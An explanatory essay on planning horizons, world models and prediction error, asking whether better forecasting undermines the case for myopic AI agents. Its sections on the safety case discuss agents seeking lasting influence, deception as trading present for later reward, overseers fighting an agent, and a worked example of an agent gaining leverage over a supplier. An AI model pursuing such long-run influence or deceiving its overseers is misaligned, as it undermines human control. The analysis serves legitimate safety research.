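# Whether better world models weaken the case for short-sighted AI agents

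## Planning horizons, world models and the argument from prediction error

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents predict what each available action would lead to and take the one with the best expected result. An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it does this. A short horizon leaves out effects, good or bad, that arrive late, but a long one relies on predictions about a future the agent may know very little about. If those predictions are bad, the longer plan can turn out worse than a shorter one.

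This difficulty gives designers one reason to build short-sighted agents, which the AI safety literature calls myopic. But predictive models keep improving, so if unreliable prediction is the reason for a short horizon, that reason may weaken, and later agents may plan further ahead and gain incentives to influence events far in the future. Whether this follows depends on several separate claims and on what "horizon" means, since people use the word for at least three different lengths.

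### An agent that orders stock

Suppose a program orders biscuits for a small shop. Each evening it reads the stock count and the deliveries on their way, then chooses how many packets to order for delivery five days later. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard arithmetic for such problems. Tomorrow's opening stock is today's opening stock, minus today's sales, plus whatever arrives overnight, and sales can't exceed what is on the shelf. The usual cost function charges b for each unit of unmet demand and h for each unit left over at closing time. In the paper's simulated tests, b was 0.9 and h was 0.1, so the charge for a missed sale was nine times the charge for a surplus unit.

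By October 2025, the system that Xie and colleagues describe was placing orders for every product that Alibaba sells on its Tmall site, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. It learns an ordering rule directly, without a model of future demand. The biscuit agent is closer to predict-then-optimise, an older method still common in the trade, which forecasts demand and then computes the best order given the forecast. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark where a single agent stocks 20 vending machines and has to allow for delivery delays, four of the five language-model agents fell short of a rule-based baseline.

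The biscuit agent forecasts with a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next given the current situation and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Models that take actions as an input matter most for planning, since the agent has to compare the results of ordering 20 packets with those of ordering 60.

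To plan more than a day ahead, the agent feeds the model's predictions back into it. It predicts Tuesday's stock from Monday's, then Wednesday's from the predicted Tuesday stock, and so on. This string of predictions is called a rollout. The one-step error is the gap between the model's prediction for the very next step and what then happens. Suppose the model predicts that customers will buy 20 packets a day, and they buy 23. The predicted stock is off by three packets after one day and by 30 after ten, provided the shelf never runs empty. This growth is called compounding error. It is mild here because the daily errors only add up. It can be much worse if the model uses its forecast of Tuesday's sales to predict Wednesday's, because each error then distorts the next prediction.

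A small one-step error therefore does not guarantee a good rollout. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several world models in isolated simulated environments and found that one of them, MoSim, had relatively low error at short range, but that this error grew exponentially as the rollout lengthened. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges.

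### Discounting and the value function

The agent also needs a rule for weighing tomorrow's profit against next month's. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, the usual rule is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. The total that the agent maximises is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

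where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ close to zero the agent is short-sighted, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and with γ close to one it gives later rewards nearly full weight. At exactly zero, the biscuit agent would never order anything: an order costs money tonight and brings in nothing for five days. Such an agent would also have no use for a forecast. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes this point in general form, with a proof that a myopic agent can act optimally without having learned how its world responds to its actions, while agents that pursue goals with several sub-goals over many steps must have learned it.

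With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead that affect the agent's choices. The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a more intuitive interpretation, in which the agent has a probability of 1 − γ at each step of permanently entering a "death" state with no further reward. Similarly, a shop with a one-in-ten chance of closing each day lasts ten days on average.

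Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, the days after the tenth carry about 35% of the total weight (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and with γ = 0.99, the days after the hundredth carry about 37%. The horizon's length in real time also depends on how often the agent decides. With γ = 0.99, it is over three months for an agent that decides once a day and about four days for one that decides every hour.

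An agent does not have to simulate all of those steps if it learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from a situation. The biscuit agent might roll its model forward for a week, then use the value function to estimate all later reward from starting the following Monday with 60 packets in stock and a delivery due on Thursday.

### Three lengths called "horizon"

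A value function lets an agent take account of rewards many more steps ahead than it simulates. DreamerV3, for example, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained it on imagined rollouts with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. Its discount factor of 0.997 gave it an effective horizon of 333 steps, and a value function estimated the rewards beyond the end of each rollout. Once trained, the agent acted without simulating anything. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced its successor, Dreamer 4, which uses the same discount factor and the same combination of imagined rollouts and a value function. It reaches diamonds through sequences of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

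Lookahead is the number of steps an agent simulates with its world model before acting. DreamerV3 has a lookahead of zero when it plays. The objective horizon is how far into the future outcomes count towards what the agent is trained or instructed to maximise. If the shop's owner scores the biscuit agent on each week's profit, its objective horizon is a week, even if it simulates a month of deliveries to maximise that week's profit. A myopic agent has a short objective horizon, so an agent with short lookahead may not be myopic.

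The reliable horizon is how far ahead a model's predictions stay accurate enough for a given decision. It depends on the model, the world and the decision. A demand forecast for the week after next that is off by 15% may be good enough for biscuits, which keep, but useless for fresh bread.

Designers who distrust their model can shorten the rollouts and leave the discount factor alone, which reduces lookahead without changing what the agent maximises, or they can lower the discount factor inside the planner. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies the second response. It separates the evaluation horizon, which the problem fixes and by which the designer judges the results, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the algorithm. Some planners convert the discount factor directly into 1/(1 − γ) steps of search. The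 paper shows, with a supporting bound on the loss, that when the model comes from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon can earn more over the evaluation horizon than planning with the evaluation horizon itself. The justified horizon is the planning horizon that gives the best real results with the available model. (*POMRL* (2022) calls much the same thing the "optimal effective planning horizon".) A shop owner who cares about the whole year might thus do best with an agent that maximises profit over the next ten days, which would be myopic in the full sense, but only because its forecasts are poor.

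### The argument from prediction error

With these terms in place, the argument that better models undo short-sightedness has four premises.

1. A short horizon is justified because predictions fail further out.
2. Better models, training and data extend reliable prediction.
3. Builders lengthen the horizon to match, or the agents lengthen it themselves.
4. A longer horizon brings incentives over long-run outcomes.

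So short-sightedness caused by model error is temporary, and when it ends, the agents gain incentives to shape the distant future. Each premise could be false, for quite different reasons.

A short horizon might be the right choice for reasons other than prediction error. Jiang and colleagues point out that practitioners commonly shorten the horizon to save computation, and a more accurate model does not by itself reduce the computation that search requires. Errors in the later steps of a plan may also do little harm. In model predictive control, as Zhu describes it, the agent plans several steps, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. The biscuit agent would revise its forecast for day 20 nineteen times before that day arrived. However, *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of predict-then-optimise systems in which the optimising stage amplified even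 small forecasting errors, and the premise that prediction error justifies a short horizon depends on errors doing this kind of damage.

A better world model does not let an agent predict further ahead if its predictions improve for the next step but not for the fiftieth. Nor does it help when the data lack the necessary information. For example, an agent could not learn from any quantity of sales records that a supermarket will open across the road in March. Accurate prediction also does not guarantee good planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a test of three versions of a world model, with a sevenfold range in one-step error, on a task called TwoRoom. At the longer of two goal distances, the two most accurate versions planned worse than a control that acted at random. The paper limits this finding to that task, that planner and that class of model. If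 it held generally, a fall in one-step error would not be a good reason to lengthen an agent's plans.

Even if models can predict reliably further ahead, someone or something still has to use those predictions. An agent can do this automatically. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that estimates the model's cumulative error around each situation and sets the planning horizon accordingly, so better predictions yield longer plans without a human decision. This changes how far the agent simulates, and it would take a separate argument to show that the horizon of its objective lengthens too. Builders may have nothing to gain from a longer horizon. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) plots profit against the length of the planning window for a battery with perfect information about the future, and finds that profit stops rising past a certain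 length. (The study calls that length the "effective planning horizon", which is not the 1/(1 − γ) defined above.) The same may be true of a biscuit order, where there may be little left to plan for once the window covers the delivery time and the next promotion.

A longer planning horizon can give an agent a control incentive over long-run outcomes. An agent has a control incentive over an outcome if being able to influence that outcome would help it score higher on its objective. Suppose the biscuit supplier favours its largest customers, and the agent could win a permanent discount by over-ordering. Over-ordering costs the shop £5 a day for 20 days, and the discount then saves it £10 a day indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is about £44 and the discounted gain about £12, so the agent does better not to over-order. With γ = 0.99, the cost is about £91 and the gain about £818.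 Raising γ has given the agent a control incentive over its standing with the supplier, though nothing about the shop has changed.

In that calculation, though, the objective horizon grew. If the owner had kept scoring the agent on each week's profit and only let it simulate three months of deliveries, the agent would have foreseen the discount but gained nothing by pursuing it. The premise is also false when the agent cannot affect the distant outcome, or when affecting it would not raise the score. And if "horizon" means lookahead at the start of the argument and objective horizon at the end, the conclusion does not follow, even if each premise is true under the meaning it uses.

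### The epistemic case and the safety case

The argument challenges one justification for myopia, the epistemic case, which holds that an agent should not act on predictions that are likely to be wrong. This justification concerns performance, so it would apply even to an agent whose goals were exactly what its owner intended, and it implies that the owner should lengthen the horizon as soon as doing so improves results.

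The safety case, by contrast, holds that an agent indifferent to the far future has less reason to seek lasting influence, whatever it can foresee. In an entry on myopia for the forum LessWrong, Dakara and abramdemski describe the extreme form as an agent that optimises only for the current query or task and does not try to influence what comes later. They list reduced instrumental incentives among its properties, meaning that it has less reason to acquire things such as resources for later use.

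Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives a version of the argument for short-sighted agents that is precise enough to check for hidden reliance on prediction error. Holtman defines an agent that goes on acting indefinitely but at each moment plans only N steps ahead. This design has three safety advantages. The agent never invests in new capabilities that pay off only after N steps, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. Mistakes in its reward function about events that can happen only in the far future have no immediate consequences. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness. None of these advantages depends on the agent's world model being wrong. Holtman mentions the danger that an agent mispredicts the results of its actions, but sets it aside to concentrate on agents whose goals are inaccurate or incomplete.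 The reasoning is therefore meant to restrain even a perfect forecaster if its goal is faulty. MONA, a training method that rewards near-term results together with an overseer's approval, belongs to the same line of thought.

The safety case for short-sighted agents faces more obvious problems than better forecasting. The post *Open Problems with Myopia* treats deception as giving up reward now for reward later, so an agent that ignores later reward should have no motive to deceive. But it warns that a deceptive agent could still arise in several ways, and it distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. A builder can choose to reward an agent only for short-term results, but this does not guarantee that the trained agent will care only about the short term.

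The two cases can support the same setting for years and then support different ones. An owner who chose γ = 0.9 because the forecasts were bad should move towards 0.99 when they improve. If the owner instead chose 0.9 so that the agent would gain nothing from cultivating the supplier, that reason for raising it doesn't apply, but keeping it at 0.9 will mean forgoing profits that the better forecasts have made attainable.

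## Why an inaccurate model favours a shorter horizon, and how data lengthens it

How much an owner should lengthen the horizon as forecasts improve depends on how quickly the damage from a bad model grows with the length of the plan. Jiang and colleagues worked this out for problems small enough to write down in full. Each problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a fixed set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a fixed set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each state that might come next.

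The agent knows the rewards but estimates the probabilities of moving between states by counting. If it has tried an action 50 times in some state, and 10 of those tries led to state B, the probability of B in its model is 20%. The agent then computes a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every state. It chooses the policy that would earn the most if the model were exact.

### Planning loss

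Write γ_eval for the discount factor that sets the evaluation horizon, and γ for the planner's own. To measure the harm done by a given γ, the paper compares two policies in the real world and judges both with γ_eval. One is the best policy there is. The other is the policy that the agent computes from its estimated model using γ. The planning loss is the difference in value between them, taken from whichever starting state makes it largest:

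loss(γ) = max over states s of [V*(s) − V_γ(s)]

Here V*(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy earns from state s onwards, and V_γ(s) is what the agent's policy earns. The best γ gives the smallest loss, and the justified horizon is 1/(1 − γ) for that γ.

If the model is exact, planning with γ_eval gives zero loss. The only reason to use a lower discount factor is then to save computation, and there is never a reason to use a higher one. More data can therefore lengthen the planning horizon until it matches the evaluation horizon, but it can't lengthen the evaluation horizon itself.

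### Longer horizons and overfitting

A biscuit agent with γ = 0 orders nothing, whatever its sales records contain, so errors in the records can't mislead it. With γ = 0.9, the right rule might be to order 20 packets every evening, or 60 on Mondays and none on other days, depending on the pattern of demand. The agent's choice now depends on its records, including any flukes in them. Statisticians call this overfitting, which happens when a method with many possible answers produces one that fits chance patterns in its sample.

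Theorem 1 of the paper makes this precise by fixing the states, actions and rewards and considering the set of policies that are optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 the set contains only one policy, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). Raising γ can add policies to the set but never removes any. If some states offer better immediate rewards than others, then at a high enough γ the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, this lower bound is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

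Every policy that the shorter horizon could have selected is still a candidate at the longer one. The proof works by slowing the world down. If a policy is optimal in some world at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a version of that world where nothing changes on about 91% of steps.

The theorem leaves open whether the set grows gradually or in one jump, which matters to a designer who wants to control its size by adjusting γ. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the set's size for randomly generated 10-state problems and found that it grows gradually.

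### A formula for the best horizon

Theorem 2 puts an upper limit on the planning loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the agent has seen n outcomes for each pair of a state and an action. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √( (1/2n) ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) )

where |Π| is the number of policies that Theorem 1 counts. The expression is easier to read in steps. Write h for the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), H for the evaluation horizon 1/(1 − γ_eval), and L for the logarithm. Divided by R_max, the bound becomes

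(H − h) + 2h² √(L/2n)

The term H − h is the loss from looking too few steps ahead. An agent that earns 1 at every step collects a total of H under the owner's discounting but only h under its own, so it could overlook rewards worth up to H − h.

The rest is the loss caused by errors in the model, which grows with the square of the horizon h. One factor of h appears because the possible next states can differ in value by as much as h, so a misjudged probability matters more when the agent counts more of the future. The other appears because errors accumulate over roughly h steps. The factor of 2 appears because the agent may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it should have picked.

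Lengthening the horizon by one step lowers the cost of short sight by 1 and raises the cost of model error by about 4h√(L/2n). The bound is smallest where these are equal:

h = ¼ √(2n/L)

This example uses 10 states, 2 actions, an evaluation horizon of 100 steps, δ = 0.05 and the maximum policy count of 1,024. Then L = ln(2 × 10 × 2 × 1,024 / 0.05), or about 13.6. The last two columns of the table below give the bound in units of R_max. No policy can lose more than 100 of these units, because no policy can earn more than that.

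| Samples per state–action pair (n) | Best horizon (h) | Matching γ | Bound on loss at h | Bound on loss at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.67 | 98 | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.90 | 95 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.97 | 85 | 165 |
| 1,090,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 |

In the bound, a hundred times as much data gives a horizon ten times as long. This square-root law is derived from the bound's h² and the 1/√n rate at which sampling error shrinks, not from measurements of an agent. The bound also has to hold for the worst possible problem. In the table, 1,000 samples per pair (20,000 in all) guarantee only that the agent loses no more than about 98 of a possible 100. *POMRL*, which builds on this result, warns that such a bound may be loose and may not have the same shape as the true loss.

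Overfitting also contributes less to the short horizon than Theorem 1 might suggest, because the policy count is inside a logarithm. If the count were 1 instead of 1,024, L would fall from 13.6 to 6.7, but the best horizon at n = 1,000 would rise only from 3.0 steps to 4.3. The best horizon is short mainly because of the h², which reflects how errors in value build up along the plan.

Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound for similar problems, using an estimate of the policy count instead of the maximum. In their plot, the full horizon was best only above 900,000 samples per pair. Another theorem by Jiang and colleagues covers agents that must also learn the rewards. It replaces the policy count with a measure of how well the available policies can fit random noise, and it has the same two opposing parts.

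### What the experiments found

For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to any of 5 states, and its average reward was a random number between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99. For each problem, they collected 1,000 datasets of each size, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories per dataset. Each trajectory consisted of ten random actions. They then planned with 11 values of γ between 0 and 0.99 and measured the loss in the true problem.

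The loss fell as γ rose from zero, reached a minimum at an intermediate value, and rose again towards 0.99. With more data, the loss was lower at every γ, and the best γ was higher. The correlation between the amount of data and the best γ was positive in almost all of the 1,000 problems, so the pattern isn't just an effect of averaging. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the pattern on problems of the same kind.

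Averaged over all the problems, however, the best γ stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps, even though the owner cared about 100 steps. The formula gives a shorter horizon still. Fifty trajectories provide about 25 samples per state–action pair, for which the formula gives half a step, so a designer who trusted it would have set γ to zero and done worse.

A horizon of two or three steps also does not carry over to other problems, because a short horizon protects against a bad model only if it is long enough for the agent to do its job. In these random worlds, every action can lead directly to half of the states, so no reward is ever far away and an agent loses little by ignoring the distant future. In the biscuit shop, however, an agent with a three-day horizon would value a sale five days from now at about 13% of its price, and at any normal mark-up it would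 order nothing.

The same pattern appears when the model is exact but the agent lacks the time to search it fully. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a planner that samples possible futures from a simulator, on a benchmark called RockSample. They gave it an accurate simulator and let it sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures before acting. The planner always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and that depth increased with the number of samples. Limited search shortens the best horizon much as limited data does, so faster computation could lengthen it even if the model never improved.

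*HaM-World* (2026) reports a test that, unlike these problems, involves a neural network. It used a learned world model on four control tasks. The experimenters froze the model after 100,000 steps of training and varied only the number of steps that the planner simulated before each action. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were between 8.8% and 85.8% worse than at the system's usual setting of 6, and planning took three to five times as long. Some of this decline may be due to the search rather than the model, because the planner considered the same number of candidate plans at every length, and good 20-step plans are harder to find than good 6-step ones. The test also varied lookahead, whereas Jiang and colleagues varied the discount factor.

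*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* isolates forecast error more cleanly. The study generated artificial electricity prices, added forecast errors that grew with distance into the future, and measured a battery's revenue with planning windows of different lengths. Larger errors shortened the most profitable window for every type of battery. The paper defines the "uncertainty gap" as the difference between that window and the longest one that would be useful with perfect information. Storage systems that charge slowly, such as hydrogen, need longer windows, so they are more exposed to bad forecasts and have more to gain from good ones. A fast battery finishes its cycle before the forecast errors become large.

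### Borrowing data from earlier tasks

An agent can also improve its model without collecting more data on the current task. *POMRL* gives an agent a series of related tasks, each with the same rewards but slightly different transition probabilities. The agent averages what it learned from earlier tasks and uses the average as a prior, a starting estimate that it blends with data from the current task. It gives the prior more weight when the tasks are more alike.

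In the main experiment, the agent faced 15 closely related tasks and saw only five outcomes per state–action pair in each. The best planning discount factor rose from below 0.5 at the start to above 0.7 by the end, which lengthened the best horizon from under two steps to more than three, although the agent had no more data on the last task than on the first. When the tasks had little in common, the best discount factor stayed around 0.5.

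In the extreme case where all the tasks are identical, the theory pools the data, so 15 tasks with 5 samples each count as 75 samples. The best horizon therefore depends on the model's accuracy, however the agent acquired it. This makes it harder to predict when an agent with little experience of its own will be ready for longer plans.

### Other ways to handle a bad model

A short horizon is only one remedy for overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues kept the discount factor at its full value and had the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. This lowers the estimated value of plans that rely on a precise sequence of steps, which are the plans most likely to exploit an error in the model. Much as with shortening the horizon, a moderate amount of assumed randomness worked best, and the ideal amount fell as data accumulated.

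Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* why such different methods have similar effects. They prove that lowering the discount factor from γ to γ_p produces the same policy as keeping γ and altering the model. At each step in the altered model, the next state is drawn with probability (γ − γ_p)/γ from one fixed distribution, regardless of the current state and action. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 therefore produces the same policy as planning with 0.99 in a model where about 9% of steps draw the next state from that distribution.

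In the supplier example, an agent with γ = 0.99 that believed in such reshuffles would not over-order to win the discount, because it would expect to lose the supplier's favour within a couple of weeks. It would behave exactly like the agent with γ = 0.9. So the discount factor in an agent's code does not fully determine how short-sighted its behaviour will be.

The equivalence also reveals a flaw in shortening the horizon. In statistical terms, the reshuffle amounts to adding imaginary observations to the data. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one for every ten real observations, so an action that the agent has tried 1,000 times gets 100, and an action that it has tried 10 times gets one. But the agent should be most sceptical about the actions it has tried least. In tests on several standard problems, adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action gave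 better results than shortening the horizon.

Planning with an inaccurate model requires some form of caution, and a shorter horizon is the crudest form. A designer who instead applies caution where the data are thin may be able to plan further ahead with the current model, which weakens the epistemic case for myopia even before models improve.

On the other side, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that a lower discount factor also helps agents that learn values directly from experience, without an explicit model, and that these agents need a larger reduction when they have less data. The benefit was larger when the data covered the states evenly, which fits the defect that Rathnam and colleagues identify, and in environments that move slowly between states, where a small sample is less representative. So replacing the world model with a value function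 does not remove the advantage of a short horizon.

### Where a longer horizon stops making a difference

With unlimited data, the planning horizon can grow to match the evaluation horizon, but the agent's behaviour may stop changing long before then. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which the set of optimal policies stays the same as γ approaches 1. They prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has one. It is named after David Blackwell, who showed in 1962 that some policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

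Suppose the agent's only choice in the supplier example is whether to pay the £5 a day for 20 days to save £10 a day afterwards. The discounted cost and gain are equal when γ²⁰ = 1/3, so the Blackwell discount factor is γ ≈ 0.947. Below that value the agent leaves the supplier alone, and above it the agent always over-orders. An effective horizon of 19 days is therefore enough to make it pursue an advantage that lasts indefinitely, and extending the horizon to 100 or 10,000 days doesn't change its choice. Such a limit does little to ease concerns about long-run incentives, because the agent already has the incentive when it reaches the limit.

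The best policy can also change and then change back as the discount factor γ rises towards 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which the agent can take a reward of 1 now, wait and receive 6 at the next step followed by a loss of 8, or wait and receive 2.67 followed by a loss of 1.78. With γ below 0.25, it takes the 1. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it chooses the 6 because it discounts the later loss more heavily than the reward, and so does worse by long-run standards than an agent with no foresight. Above 0.5 it returns to taking the 1, although the third option ties with it at exactly 0.75. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, which corresponds to a horizon of four steps.

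The paper derives an upper limit on the Blackwell factor from the number of states and the precision of the probabilities and rewards, but the limit is extremely loose. For a problem with two states, probabilities in tenths and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit corresponds to a horizon of more than 10²² steps. The Blackwell factor will usually be far lower in real problems, but nobody can assume this in advance.

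*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) restates the trade-off using the Blackwell factor. It divides the planning loss into bias, which is the loss from a short horizon when the model is exact, and variance, which is the further loss from errors in the model. At discount factors above the Blackwell factor, the bias is zero, so an agent with an imperfect model gains nothing by planning further ahead and exposes itself to more error.

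### Problems that need little foresight

How much bias a short horizon causes depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) considers agents with accurate models and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon. One feature, which Lefebvre and Durand adopt, is action variation. It measures the largest difference that a choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2. In deterministic problems it is often 2. When it is 0, the agent's actions don't affect the next state, so an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing.

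Suppose the shop also sells fresh bread, which arrives every morning, and throws out what is left every night. Today's order affects today's profit but not tomorrow's stock. An agent that orders bread therefore needs to forecast only one day, and better long-range prediction gives its owner no reason to lengthen the horizon. Lefebvre and Durand make a similar case for recommender systems whose present suggestions do not affect the outcome of later ones. The assumption that today's choices do not affect later outcomes is a strong one, since a bad loaf may lose the shop a customer for good.

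An agent that sees only part of its situation may also do best with a short horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell. It was zero with a single observation, because an agent that can't tell one situation from another can't steer towards a better one. The average loss from using a short horizon also fell.

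These agents chose each action from the latest observation alone. An agent that remembers earlier observations can often work out some of what it can't see, and would then benefit more from a long horizon. The limit therefore depends partly on the agent, and better sensors or memory could relax it, just as more data relaxes the limit from model error.

The results were less clear in a test with a neural network. The researchers trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors between 0 and 0.98, and added random noise to the sensor readings. With clean readings, the longest horizon did best, as expected for a task where an early mistake can make the pole fall much later. With moderate noise, some shorter horizons did better than the longest. With heavy noise, the agents failed to learn the task at any horizon.

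## How prediction error grows, and how much horizon extra accuracy buys

In the formula that Jiang and colleagues derived, a model ten times as accurate supports a plan ten times as long. This ratio doesn't hold in general, because it depends on what happens to a small mistake as the rollout continues. The mistake may wreck the plan at once, add to earlier mistakes, multiply, or fade away. Some systems also have a point beyond which no amount of accuracy helps. Even if better models do extend reliable prediction, the gain could therefore be anywhere from six steps to several hundred.

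### When one wrong step ruins the plan

Suppose a parcel has to make a series of train connections, and one missed connection means that it never arrives. An agent plans the route and judges each connection correctly with probability p. If its mistakes are independent, it gets t connections right in a row with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for H, the length of task at which the success rate falls to s:

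H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of 50%, an agent with p = 0.99 can complete 69 steps and an agent with p = 0.999 can complete 693. Requiring 99% success reduces these horizons to one step and ten, but the second agent's is still about ten times as long. When p is close to 1, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate.

Sinha and colleagues point out that small improvements in step accuracy can greatly lengthen an agent's horizon, even though people usually take pᵗ as bad news about long tasks. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% correspond to 69, 138 and 277 steps. On a chart of step accuracy, these gains would seem to be shrinking.

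The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and the language models they tested did not keep a constant accuracy on long tasks. Independence matters a great deal, because if an agent's 1% error rate came entirely from 1% of routes that it always gets wrong, it would complete 99% of routes of any length. Recovery matters too, because an agent that notices a missed connection and replans loses some time but can still deliver the parcel.

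### Errors that add up

Most mistakes in the biscuit shop cost some money without ruining the plan. Suppose that at each step the model has a small probability ε of sending the rollout down a wrong path, and that on a wrong path the predicted reward is off by up to 1 per step. By step t, the chance that the rollout has gone wrong is about tε. Over h steps, the error in the plan's predicted value is then at most about

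ε(1 + 2 + … + h) ≈ εh²/2

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this error, which grows with the square of the horizon, a major issue in learning a model and attributes it mainly to training unconstrained models on prediction loss alone.

If the owner will tolerate a total error of c, the longest acceptable horizon is √(2c/ε). With c = 1, this is about 14 steps for ε = 0.01 and about 45 steps for ε = 0.001, so cutting ε to a tenth makes the horizon only about three times as long.

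The formula of Jiang and colleagues also contains a squared horizon, but extra accuracy lengthens the horizon more than it would under a fixed error tolerance, because their planner accepts more error as its plans get longer. An owner who tolerates an error of 10% of the total reward also accepts more error in longer plans. Setting εh²/2 equal to 0.1h gives h = 0.2/ε, or 20 steps for ε = 0.01 and 200 for ε = 0.001. A shop that would go bankrupt if it lost £500 has a fixed tolerance, while a large chain that budgets for a percentage error has a proportional one, so the same improvement in forecasting would lengthen the chain's plans much more.

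A hundredfold increase in data lengthens the horizon tenfold in Jiang and colleagues' formula, but would lengthen it only about threefold under a fixed tolerance.

### Errors that multiply

On a billiard table, two almost identical shots end up further apart after every collision. The Lipschitz constant, L, measures this tendency. It is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two situations. If L is above 1, an initial error e can grow to eLⁿ after n steps, and it reaches a tolerance of τ at

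H = ln(τ/e) / ln(L)

With L = 1.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, an initial error of 0.001 gives a horizon of about 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives about 17. Each further tenfold reduction in the initial error adds about 5.7 steps. A horizon of 100 steps would require an initial error of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

A learned model makes a fresh error at every step as well as carrying the old ones forward. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, cover this case. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to shift the predicted probabilities to match the real ones. If the error of a single step is never more than Δ, they prove that the error after n steps is at most

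Δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With the same numbers, this reduces the horizons to about 10 and 15 steps, and a tenfold improvement in accuracy still adds about six steps. Slower error growth would help more. If L were 1.1 instead of 1.5, the initial error of 0.001 would take 48 steps to reach the tolerance.

The L in this bound is the smaller of two constants, the model's and the world's, so a designer can tighten the bound by training a smoother model. Asadi and colleagues report experiments in which controlling the model's constant improved results. But a model that is too smooth makes wrong predictions when the world drives situations apart. If two situations start 1 unit apart and the world moves them to 1.5 units apart, while the model keeps them within 1 unit, then the model's next-step prediction is off by at least 0.25 units for one of them.

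The bound is exact for some deterministic, linear systems, but it can be far too pessimistic elsewhere. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) trained models of networks in which each node's state depends on its neighbours. They used the network and the model's weights to estimate how much each step could amplify an error, and the factors ranged from 8.7 to 225. Errors growing that fast would swamp any forecast within a few steps. But the typical error barely changed between step 4 and step 32 on all seven types of network. Errors did blow up in five of the 21 runs, including all three on one type of network, but that type had an estimated factor of only 24. An L calculated this way is therefore a poor guide to an agent's actual horizon.

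### Errors that fade

If L is below 1, each step shrinks old errors, and the sum in Asadi and colleagues' bound never exceeds Δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a rollout of any length has at most ten times the error of a single step.

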